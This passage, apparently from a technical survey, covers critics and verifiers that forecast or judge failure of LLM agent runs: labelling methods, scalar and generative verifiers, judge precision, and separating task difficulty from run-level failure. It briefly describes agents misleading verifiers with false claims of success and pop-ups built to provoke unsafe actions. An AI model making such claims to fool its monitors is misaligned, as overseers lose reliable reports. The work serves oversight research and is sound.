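A critic can still learn the correct value from the same labels. In the toy shopping task, a basket with the wrong size had a value of 0.30. If 100 runs reach that basket, about 30 succeed, so the critic is trained on about 30 ones and 70 zeros for the same prefix. Predicting their average, 0.30, minimizes both squared error and the usual cross-entropy loss. Each label is a single draw from the distribution the critic should learn, as if the developer had used Monte Carlo continuation with n = 1.

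This works only if the training data contains enough similar prefixes for the critic to average over. A thousand runs of 30 steps yield 30,000 labels but only a thousand outcomes, and a large critic can memorize which task or repository each outcome came from. The runs must also be a fair sample of the agent's behavior. If a developer weights successes and failures equally, as Tsao and colleagues do in their classifier for robot training, the scores shift. With an overall success rate of 20%, a prefix whose true value is 0.20 would get a score of 0.50. The developer can correct this if they know the original rate.

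Run length can also shift the critic's estimates. Liu and colleagues also use hindsight labels, and their loss divides each run's contribution by its number of steps so that long runs don't dominate. But failed runs are often longer. On GAIA, Fan and colleagues found that failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. Suppose half the runs from a given prefix succeed with a total of four steps each and half fail with a total of eight. Each success then has twice the weight of each failure, and the critic learns a success probability of 0.67 instead of 0.50. Overestimates like this can make an alarm miss failures.

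Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, reject both copied outcomes and Monte Carlo labels because neither shows whether a step is itself correct. They argue that a Monte Carlo label depends on the continuations and the policy that produced them, which makes the error hard to locate. This objection is sound when the goal is to find the faulty line of a proof, but a forecast of failure has to depend on the policy that continues the run.

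Their alternative also trains the critic only on final outcomes. The critic gives each prefix a probability of containing an error, and a formula combines these into one score for the whole run, with most of the weight on the highest probabilities. For example, prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.48, would give a run score of 0.87 at one setting of the formula. Taking the maximum failed in their preliminary experiments, because the critic learned to judge the final prefix and gave all the others the same uninformative score. The method assumes that one uncorrected error spoils the whole solution, and the experiments are on mathematics. Agents repair mistakes more often, as the right-hand column of the table above suggests. Jia and colleagues describe an extension to reasoning with backtracking, but their main analysis excludes it.

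### Measuring progress before the end

Some environments report partial results while the agent is still working. In a ScienceWorld task that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the agent has to find a living thing, focus on it and move it to an orange box in the kitchen. The score was 0.08 after the agent looked around, 0.58 after it focused on a bird's egg, 0.67 after it picked up the egg, 0.83 after it entered the kitchen and 1.00 at the end. A developer could use these scores, or the differences between them, as labels without rerunning the task.

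Such a score, like a count of completed subgoals, can be far from the chance of success. After focusing on the egg, the agent has only three easy moves left, so a competent agent's value at that point is probably well above 0.58.

For a coding agent, the natural measure of progress is the share of tests that the current patch passes. The developer copies the repository after each edit and runs the tests on the copy, which takes one test run per edit and no additional model calls. Counting all tests together can mislead. If a bug report comes with three tests for the repair and 40 that already pass, untouched code scores 93%. It is better to count the repair tests separately and use the others to detect new damage. Even then, the label can fall while the agent is making progress, for instance when it has renamed a function but not yet updated the code that calls it.

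Test progress also doesn't change before the first edit. In the Matplotlib run, all 22 steps before that edit would have had the same label, although the measured chance of success had already fallen to zero at step 6. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* also uses test progress. A monitor that uses it must not read the hidden tests that decide the outcome.

Partial credit can affect how success is defined. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated applications, the reward is the share of goal checks passed, and Liu and colleagues count a run as successful only if it passes all of them. Their criterion for ScienceWorld is much looser. A run succeeds if it scores above zero and the environment marks it as completed, which can also happen when the run reaches the step limit. An agent that did nothing useful after its first 0.08 points could therefore count as successful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge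 this and apply the same rule to every method, so their comparisons remain fair, but a critic trained on this outcome predicts something much weaker than finishing the task.

### Step labels from people and stronger models

Human annotators can label an agent's steps in any environment because they need only the transcript. Fan and colleagues built the largest such collection for tool-using agents among the works discussed here, with 8,509 labeled steps from 1,000 runs in which five models attempted 200 tasks each. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, a failed request to a valid web address gets 0. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

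Two annotators with computer science degrees labeled each run independently, producing about 17,000 judgments. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.767. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. The annotators could see official solutions and three language models' labels, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the model labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, which suggests that the model labels had some influence on the annotators but didn't determine their judgments.

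Language models cost less than human annotators but make more mistakes. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail labeled too many steps correct. They also had trouble with neutral steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later in the run. This difficulty comes partly from the labels themselves, because human annotators saw the complete run, while a live critic has only the steps so far.

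Step labels of this kind are a poor basis for estimating an agent's chance of success. The smallest agent in the collection, a four-billion-parameter Qwen, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes. A critic that averaged step quality would rate this agent too highly.

A model can learn to produce such labels from a modest amount of data. After reinforcement learning on 800 of the labeled runs, a model's accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Qiu and colleagues trained their data analysis critic on just over 7,000 examples. The step labels came from an annotation process that was given additional domain knowledge. When the four-billion-parameter critic selected among several attempts, results improved by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, two data analysis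 benchmarks. Three existing process reward models had failed to beat a majority vote on part of DABStep, so labels from the right domain seem to matter more here than the critic's size.

A strong agent can also supply demonstrations instead of judgments. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, uses 10,000 runs of an expert agent that succeeds on 91.0% of the unseen ALFWorld games. It computes an implied reward for each action from two successive critic scores, and trains the critic to make this reward high for the expert's actions and low for the learning agent's. The learning agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, while the outcome-based method reached only 73.9% after its first round, despite using 70,000 runs. Because InversePRM's labels don't use outcomes, the critic's scores can't naturally be interpreted as probabilities.

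### Whether critics rank alternative actions correctly

A critic can predict returns well on average but fail to distinguish a good action from a bad one at the same point in a run. Liu and colleagues tested this on critics trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a critic learns to predict the agent's future reward. They sampled several actions from the same prefix and continued the run several times after each. They then checked whether the critic ranked each pair of actions in the same order as their average returns.

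On both ALFWorld and WebShop, the match got worse with more steps remaining, and it approached chance in the third of prefixes farthest from the end. The critic's return estimates also got worse farther from the end. Its ranking accuracy improved overall during training, but unevenly.

Part of this decline may come from the reference ranking, which is also noisy because it is estimated from sampled continuations. Suppose two actions lead to success with probability 0.55 and 0.45. With eight continuations each, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about two times in three. Early in a run, an agent has many chances to recover, so the true differences between actions are often small and the reference is least reliable. The decline is therefore better evidence that early actions are hard to rank than that the critic's scores for them are uninformative.

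Their remedy, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which learns the probability of success from hindsight labels. Each action then receives credit for later changes in this probability, with the same kind of λ-weighting as in the method of Xi and colleagues. SCALE adds this credit to the usual return-based advantage, but gives the credit less weight when the success predictions are poor. The weight is the product of two measures, each of which compares the prediction errors with those of a constant forecast. For a critic that is right on average, the two measures are nearly equal, so the weight is roughly the square of either one. If half the runs succeed, a constant forecast of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.20 improves on that by 20%, so its weight is only about 0.04. With an error of 0.10, the improvement is 60% and the weight is about 0.36.

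They also show that if the success output's scores are never wrong by more than ε, the expected credit ranks two actions correctly whenever their true success probabilities differ by more than 2ε. With errors of up to 0.10, the probabilities must differ by more than 0.20 to guarantee the right order. If the difference is smaller, the ranking may be wrong however many runs the developer collects.

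With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 80.4% and 68.7% for ordinary PPO. It beat the best competing methods by 2.9 and 4.1 percentage points. Removing the success output from an eight-billion-parameter agent lowered its average BFCL score from 51.75 to 43.25, still above ordinary PPO's 36.25, so the success output accounts for only part of the gain.

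Another variant gave each action credit only for the immediate change in predicted success. It scored 39.75 on BFCL, below the 46.25 of a variant that kept the success output but gave no credit for it. This suggests that a one-step drop in a critic's score does not prove that an action was bad.

SCALE uses the same runs and final outcomes as its competitors, so its improvement does not come from new information. Liu and colleagues report that SCALE's critic predicts returns better than PPO's, but they report the ranking test only for the ordinary critic. It is therefore still uncertain whether the success output ranks early actions better. A monitor doesn't have to rank actions from the same prefix, but its early alarms depend on predictions made far from the end of a run, where accuracy falls.

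### Costs and requirements of each method

The costs in this table are in addition to collecting the original runs.

| Method | Additional cost | Resets to a prefix | Dependence on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo continuation | Very high: 240 continuations for a 30-step run with n = 8 | Required | Full: estimates the value for the agent that continues |
| Averaging runs that share a history | Many runs of the same task | Only to the start of the task | Full: estimates the value for the agent that made the runs |
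| Temporal difference | Scoring every step again as the critic changes | None | Full, with added bias from the critic's own errors |
| Final outcome copied back | Almost none | None | Full: fair on average if the runs are a representative sample |
| Measured progress | One check per step or edit | None, but checks may need a copy of the environment | None for the label itself; its relation to success differs by agent |
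| Labels from people or models | High for people, moderate for models | None | Little: measures the quality of steps under a written standard |

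## Scalar critics and generative verifiers compared

The same labels can train a scalar critic or a generative verifier. The scalar critic needs only one forward pass through the network. The verifier writes an assessment, which adds time and cost to every check, so it is only worthwhile if the assessment improves the scores or is useful to someone.

### How a scalar critic computes its score

Developers usually build a scalar critic from a pretrained language model. They remove the output layer, which predicts the next token, and replace it with a linear layer that has a single output. The model converts the prefix hₜ into one vector of numbers per token. The critic takes the vector z of the last token, or an average over all tokens, and computes

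p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the label is the outcome Y, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −Y log p − (1 − Y) log(1 − p), or the squared error, (Y − p)².

A developer can also keep the original output layer, add a question such as "Will this run succeed?", and compare the raw scores (logits) ℓ that the model gives to the answers "Yes" and "No":

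p = e^ℓ(Yes) / (e^ℓ(Yes) + e^ℓ(No)) = σ(ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No))

Each logit is the dot product of z and a stored vector for that answer, so this version is also a linear layer, whose weights are the difference between the two stored vectors. This helps in practice because these weights already carry some meaning before training, whereas a new layer's weights start out random.

When the data consist of preferred and rejected actions instead of outcomes, developers often train the critic with the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(s(a⁺) − s(a⁻)), where s is the critic's raw score, a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ is the rejected one. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the critic learns to rank actions, but the loss does not determine the absolute level of its scores. An operator would need to compare the scores with outcomes before setting a sensible alarm threshold.

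### How a generative verifier computes its score

A generative verifier samples a written assessment r and then a verdict. The developer can read the score from the probability of the answer "Yes" after the assessment, and average it over K samples:

S(hₜ) = (1/K) × [P(Yes | hₜ, r₁) + … + P(Yes | hₜ, r_K)]

The alternative is to count how many of the K verdicts are "Yes". Both methods estimate how often the verifier would conclude "Yes", but counting is noisier because it ignores how close each verdict was. With five samples, it can return only six different scores. The difference is small if each assessment already determines the verdict, because the probability of "Yes" is then close to 0 or 1.

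Neither score is automatically a probability of success. If an agent completes the task from a certain prefix 60% of the time, a verifier that correctly predicts success is more likely than failure may output "Yes" in every sample, giving a score of 1.0. To get 0.6, the developer has to train the verifier on outcomes or recalibrate its scores.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design. A fine-tuned language model reasons in writing, and the developer then reads off the probability of an answer token. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which applies written reasoning to process reward models. More recent verifiers often learn by reinforcement learning and write their score as text.

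Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, use this last form to estimate values. Their critic receives a mathematics problem, a partial solution, the size of the model that is solving it and that model's average success rate. It writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get a forecast v. Its reward in training is 1 − (Y − v)². The expected reward is highest when v equals the average outcome, so the critic learns to predict a probability of success rather than only a verdict. The coarse scale is a drawback for an operator who wants to stop only nearly hopeless runs, because values of 0.01 and 0.04 both round to 0.

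### A controlled comparison on mathematics

Shan and colleagues trained both designs to predict the success of the same fixed eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested the critics on 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems and estimated the true value of each prefix from 16 continuations. The critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten training runs per size. Larger scalar critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and results varied a lot between training runs. The generative critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as model size increased.

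Shan and colleagues draw their explanation from complexity theory. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. Written reasoning adds steps because the model can use each token it writes to produce the next. The theory concerns constructed worst cases and, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, assumes longer reasoning than a practical critic can write. The measured errors are therefore better evidence than the theory.

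They also tested the critics on problems increasingly unlike the training data. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Test problems | Distance from training data | Scalar | Generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training collection) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
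| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The largest relative reduction in error, over 50%, was on AIME, but it comes from only 30 problems. Both critics also had lower errors there than on the training collection, probably because the Qwen model rarely solves such problems, so a forecast close to zero is usually about right. The largest absolute reduction was on MATH500. The pattern still favors the generative critic, since its relative advantage was at least 39% on all three unfamiliar collections and only 20% on the training collection.

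This evidence is about mathematics rather than agent runs, and the prefixes contained no web pages, tool results or other responses from an environment. The experiment also kept the same solver, so it tests state shift but not target shift.

The generative critic was also better at ranking alternatives. It picked the better of two possible continuations of a solution 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the scalar critic. With eight candidates, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time and the scalar critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

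Written reasoning alone did not produce accurate estimates. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate values, its error was 0.164, or 0.129 if the prompt described the solver. Their trained eight-billion-parameter generative critic had an error of 0.051, and the scalar critic had an error of 0.067. The generative critic had first learned to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, but skipping that stage raised its error only to 0.056, so most of its accuracy came from training on the solver's outcomes. A newer model might give better forecasts, but it would still need data on how often this particular solver succeeds.

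### Web-Shepherd: a checklist verifier for web agents

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, apply the generative design to web tasks. Their verifier first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, typically of three to five subgoals. For each proposed action, it reads the page, the earlier steps and the agent's reasoning, writes a short assessment, and labels every checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items and K sampled assessments, the step score is

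r = (1/KL) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where the sum runs over all items and samples, with K = 5 in the experiments.

For the shopping agent that has to order a shirt in size M, the checklist might be to open the right product, select size M and confirm the order. After the agent opens the right product, suppose the verifier gives the first item a 0.90 probability of "Yes" and 0.10 of "In Progress", the second a 0.20 probability of "In Progress", and the third a certain "No". With "In Progress" counted as half, the step score is (0.95 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.35. The value at this point was 0.78 for this agent and 0.88 for the agent that was better at correcting the size. The verifier would give both agents 0.35 because its score measures how much of the checklist is complete.

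For the training data, people wrote tasks for 50 websites and then carried them out, which left 851 usable tasks. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, and Kim and colleagues generated more from additional instructions, for a total of about 3,600. For each human action, they sampled alternatives from several language models and removed those that were probably valid too. This produced 9,473 chosen and 30,960 rejected actions, which make up the roughly 40,000 step annotations they report. The labels compare actions with a human demonstration, so they don't measure how often an agent succeeds after each action.

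Their benchmark, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step the verifier has to score the human's action above four rejected ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the part based on WebArena, a set of self-hosted test websites, the results were:

| Verifier | Correct steps | Tasks with every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a checklist | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o with a checklist | 53.6% | 15% |
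| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 85.5% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 85% |

This part contains only 20 tasks, so 85% means 17 of them. On the larger part, based on recorded demonstrations from real websites, the eight-billion-parameter model was right at every step in 51% to 61% of tasks. All these figures use reference checklists. When the model wrote its own checklists, that range fell to 39% to 50%.

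The method of reading the score mattered more than model size. When the larger model gave one written verdict per checklist item, every step was correct in 15% of tasks, averaged over the benchmark. Using the token probabilities from the same assessment raised this to 48%. Averaging five written verdicts gave 52%, and averaging the probabilities from five assessments gave 64%. The smaller model reached 51% with this last method. Ties probably explain much of the gap between the reading methods. With four checklist items, written verdicts allow only nine scores, so several of the five candidate actions will often tie.

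Kim and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss. It did worse than Web-Shepherd, especially on the WebArena tasks, which come from outside the training data. They attribute this to poor use of the checklist. The result agrees with the mathematics study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing an assessment, because the two models also differ in their loss and only Web-Shepherd learned from the text of the assessments.

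In the guided search, an agent proposes five actions at each step and takes the highest-scoring one. The table gives success rates on 165 WebArena tasks.

| Agent | No search | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6% | 24.2% | 32.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.7% | 37.0% | 39.4% |

For the GPT-4o-mini agent, the larger Web-Shepherd increased the number of solved tasks from 39 to 57, a gain of 10.9 percentage points. The abstract reports this as the gain over using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, but that gain was 10.3 points. With the stronger agent, using GPT-4o-mini to choose actions was worse than having no verifier.

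These results concern selecting actions, and a model that does this well can still be poor at monitoring. In work on their coding verifier SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that calibration needs a separate test. The closest evidence for monitoring is a comparison of 30 successful and 30 failed web runs, in which Web-Shepherd's scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. But Kim and colleagues plotted the scores against the fraction of the run completed, which an operator doesn't know while the agent is working, so a flat score after ten steps could mean either that the agent is stuck or that the task is long.

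### How reliable judges are on finished runs

Researchers have tested prompted language models more often as judges of finished runs than as monitors of ongoing ones. In studies of judges, a positive is usually a run that the judge accepts as successful, so a false positive is an undetected failure. The convention is reversed for monitors, where a false positive is an unnecessary alarm.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. A second annotator reviewed some of the runs and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. None of the 12 language-model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful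 runs.

These figures mean different things to an operator depending on how often runs succeed. If 300 of 1,000 runs had succeeded, a judge with these figures would accept 249 of them, along with 108 of the 700 failures. Used as a monitor, it would correctly reject 85% of failures (its failure recall) and wrongly reject 17% of successes (its false-stop rate). Precision varied by task type, from 63% on two of the benchmarks to 95% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in workplace software.

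The benchmarks' rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. A critic trained on such checks learns to predict the probability of passing them, which can be well below the probability of doing what the user wanted.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a different test with a nearly identical name. It measures how often a multimodal model picks the better of two possible responses at one step. The 1,136 pairs cover areas such as web navigation, driving, household tasks and travel planning, and guessing would score 50%. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 61.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely, from 73.2% on planning to 39.2% on safety. Men and colleagues kept pairs that were moderately or very difficult for smaller models, so accuracy on ordinary steps would probably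 be higher. All the models tested date from 2024.

A 2026 web verifier looks much better. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system based on GPT-5.2 that works in several stages:

1. It writes success criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run, so that the agent's behavior cannot influence them.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and selects the most relevant ones for each.
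3. It extracts evidence from these screenshots and rescores the criteria, giving the screenshots priority over the agent's claims.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, and then decides whether the user's goal was met.

Rosset and colleagues report that the system agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. They attribute roughly half of the improvement during development to better criteria. They report a false-positive rate near zero in the abstract and 1% to 8% in the introduction. Of two older judges, WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%. But the older judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the system's design from that of a stronger model.

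In its original test on 300 tasks, the WebVoyager judge agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A single validation like this is not enough to rely on, so a judge should also be checked on runs by the agent it will assess.

The system also gives a separate process score, which doesn't penalize obstacles outside the agent's control. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get a full process score even though the user gets nothing. The score is fair as an assessment of the agent's work but would be misleading as a forecast of success.

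### Cost and delay

A scalar critic can score every prefix in a single pass over the run, because a language model computes a vector for each token from the tokens before it. A generative verifier has to write a new assessment for each prefix. In the mathematics study, it wrote about 300 tokens for every 120 tokens of solution, so it processed 3.5 times as many tokens as a scalar critic would have. Including the solver's computation, a complete round of training took 2.1 times as much computation.

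The ratio would be smaller for a web agent that reads long pages. If each step added 5,000 tokens of page text, a 300-token assessment would add only 6%, provided that the verifier can reuse its earlier processing. The delay is harder to reduce, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one by one. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token assessment takes six seconds, or three minutes over a 30-step run if the agent waits for each one. If the agent doesn't wait, it may send an email or place an order before the verifier raises an alarm.

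A small specialized model can cost far less than a large general one. Kim and colleagues estimate a cost of $4.67 per 1,000 benchmark instances for the three-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd and $435.74 for GPT-4o. For Web-Shepherd, they assume a fully used GPU at $1.19 per hour, or about 14 seconds of GPU time per instance. An operator watching only a few agents would leave that GPU idle much of the time and pay more per check.

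The most thorough verifiers are too slow for frequent live checks. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that makes tens of tool and model calls per run and costs about ten times as much as a single-call judge, so it is better suited to filtering runs and assigning rewards than to interactive use. The verifier also abstains when a recording contains no evidence for a requirement, whereas many judges have to guess.

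Training a small judge on a large one's verdicts also cuts costs. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to judge completed web runs during training, and also trains an eight-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 runs labeled by GPT-4.1. The smaller judge probably learns some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

### Explanations and the agent's own account

Unlike a score of 0.30, a written assessment such as "The agent has selected size L, but the user asked for M" can help someone decide what to do about an alarm, because it shows what needs fixing. Rosset and colleagues' verifier also identifies the step where a failure occurred and classifies the failure using seven categories with 24 subtypes.

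Kim and colleagues tested whether a verifier's written assessments help an agent. When the score fell from one step to the next, the agent received the assessment and could revise its action. Its success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, a gain of seven tasks out of 165, which is too small to rule out chance. The assessments were sometimes wrong. Web-Shepherd gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the needed button, and some of its checklists required page sections that did not exist. A person can at least notice such errors by reading the text, but a scalar critic's score gives no clue to why it is wrong.

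Verifiers can also be misled by what they read, such as an agent's claim that it has placed an order when the page shows an error. Lù and colleagues' results suggest that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. A GPT-4o-mini judge that saw only the agent's reasoning and actions had a precision of 60.7%. Adding the final page, as both text and image, raised precision only to 62.1%, even though that page often contains the best evidence of success.

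Rosset and colleagues score the criteria once without screenshots and once with them. A large difference suggests that the agent claimed something the pages don't support. Screenshots can also be deceptive. On Men and colleagues' web safety pairs, which include pop-ups designed to provoke unsafe actions, GPT-4o chose the better response 17.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

An agent's claims about its own progress may also mislead scalar critics. If successful agents in the training data usually wrote "task completed" near the end, a scalar critic could learn to raise its score whenever that phrase appears. A developer can test a scalar critic or a generative verifier by removing or changing the agent's claims, leaving the actions and observations alone, and measuring how much the scores change.

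### Choosing a design for each job

The evidence favors generative verifiers for **choosing among possible actions**. Web-Shepherd improved two web agents, and the mathematics study also found better rankings. The highest-scoring action isn't always the one to take first, so *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model's scores with a check for actions that permanently change a website, and delays those until they seem justified. Its agent succeeded on 54.6% of WebArena tasks, but the system has several other components, so this figure doesn't show how much the scores contributed. For coding, *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model based on written criteria to drop weak actions during a run, which avoids the delay of sampling many complete runs and ranking them afterward.

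Generative verifiers, preferably ones that examine the evidence in stages, are also the better choice for judging finished runs. Their delay matters little once a run is over, and a false verdict can do lasting damage if it becomes a training label. A single prompted judge is riskier, given the limited precision that Lù and colleagues measured.

When training an agent, the choice between a scalar and a generative critic depends more on the compute budget. A scalar critic, the success output in Liu and colleagues' SCALE, already helped agents in text games and web shopping. On six mathematics benchmarks, a single training run with a generative critic reached an average score of 51.9%, while three runs with a scalar critic averaged 50.9%. The generative critic needed about twice the computation for this small gain.

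A scalar critic is the practical starting point for checking every step of a live run because it adds little computation or delay. The comparisons above don't show that it forecasts agent failures more accurately than a generative verifier. The prompted GPT-5's poor forecasts suggest that the critic should be trained on outcomes from the agent it will monitor.

An operator can also run a scalar critic at every step and a generative verifier only when the critic flags the run. Suppose the critic flags 90% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones, and the verifier confirms 80% of the correct alarms and 25% of the false ones. Together they would catch 72% of failures and stop 5% of successful runs. The verifier reduces unnecessary stops but cannot catch a failure that the critic missed. It will also remove fewer false alarms than separate tests would suggest if the same misleading claim by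 the agent fools both models.

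## Separating hard tasks from runs that are going wrong

Researchers usually summarize a monitor's accuracy as a single AUROC computed over runs of many different tasks, so a monitor can score well just by recognizing hard tasks. That helps an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but deciding whether to stop a run and retry the task requires knowing how that run differs from other runs of the same task.

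### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from the web framework Django. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that never reads a run and uses the task's failure rate as its failure score would give 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard task.

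The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs, and ties count as half.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is therefore 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task, because runs of the same task always tie. With an alarm threshold of 0.50, this predictor would stop all ten runs of the hard task and none of the easy one, giving it a failure recall of 90% and a false-stop rate of 10%, which look excellent. Restarting a stopped run would only give the agent another attempt with the same 10% chance of success.

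### Same-unit and cross-unit pairs

Let a *unit* be one agent working on one task. If unit u has F(u) failed and S(u) successful runs, it contributes F(u) × S(u) same-unit pairs. All other pairs are cross-unit. The AUROC over all runs, called *pooled AUROC*, is a weighted average of the two:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

w = Σ F(u)S(u) / (Σ F(u) × Σ S(u))

A_within is the within-task AUROC, computed over all same-unit pairs. Only *mixed units*, which have at least one success and one failure, contribute pairs, and units with more pairs count more. In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.99.

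The weight w shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks, half like the easy Django task and half like the hard one, same-unit pairs make up only 0.07% of the total. Ranking all of them correctly, instead of at chance, would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC. Information about a run would also improve some cross-unit comparisons, but the pooled figure cannot show whether an improvement came from information about the run or about the task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that a dataset with one attempt per problem has no same-unit pairs, so its AUROC alone cannot show that a predictor uses any information about the individual attempt.

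### What repeated runs show

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected public datasets in which the same agent attempts the same task several times.

| Dataset | Agent model | Runs | Tasks | Mixed units | Same-unit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
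| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Qwen3.6-35B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | not reported |

In every dataset with a reported figure, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare runs from different units. The share of mixed units, which contain both successes and failures, depends partly on the number of attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 27% chance of producing both outcomes in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

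The main control is a *difficulty oracle*, which scores a run by how often the same agent failed in its other runs of the task, without reading the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent data and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Published AUROCs for monitors that read the run are typically 0.85 to 0.94. In the within-task comparison, the oracle gives all of an agent's runs of a task the same failure rate, so its AUROC is 0.50 by construction.

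An operator has no such history for a new task. A predictor that saw only the bug report's text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of just 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. Predictors that read the first 2 to 20 turns of a SWE-rebench run had a pooled AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67, but their within-task AUROC stayed near 0.50. The pooled improvement probably came from information about the task in the agent's early steps, such as how much code it has to read.

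On LiveClawBench, predicting outcomes from the benchmark's own difficulty levels and domain labels gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while using the model's identity gave 0.568, so most of the cross-unit signal comes from differences between tasks. Using the agent's record on the same task gave 0.894. Adding features from the complete run raised this to 0.923 but hardly changed the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

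The pattern also appears outside coding. In τ²-Bench's customer service dialogues, at most 0.16% of pairs in any domain came from the same unit. Scoring each run by the failure rate of its unit's other runs gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration.

### Predicting failure from the task alone

A predictor can also estimate difficulty before anyone has run the agent on the task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapt item response theory, which test designers use to measure students and exam questions on a common scale. An agent with ability θ completes a task of difficulty β with probability

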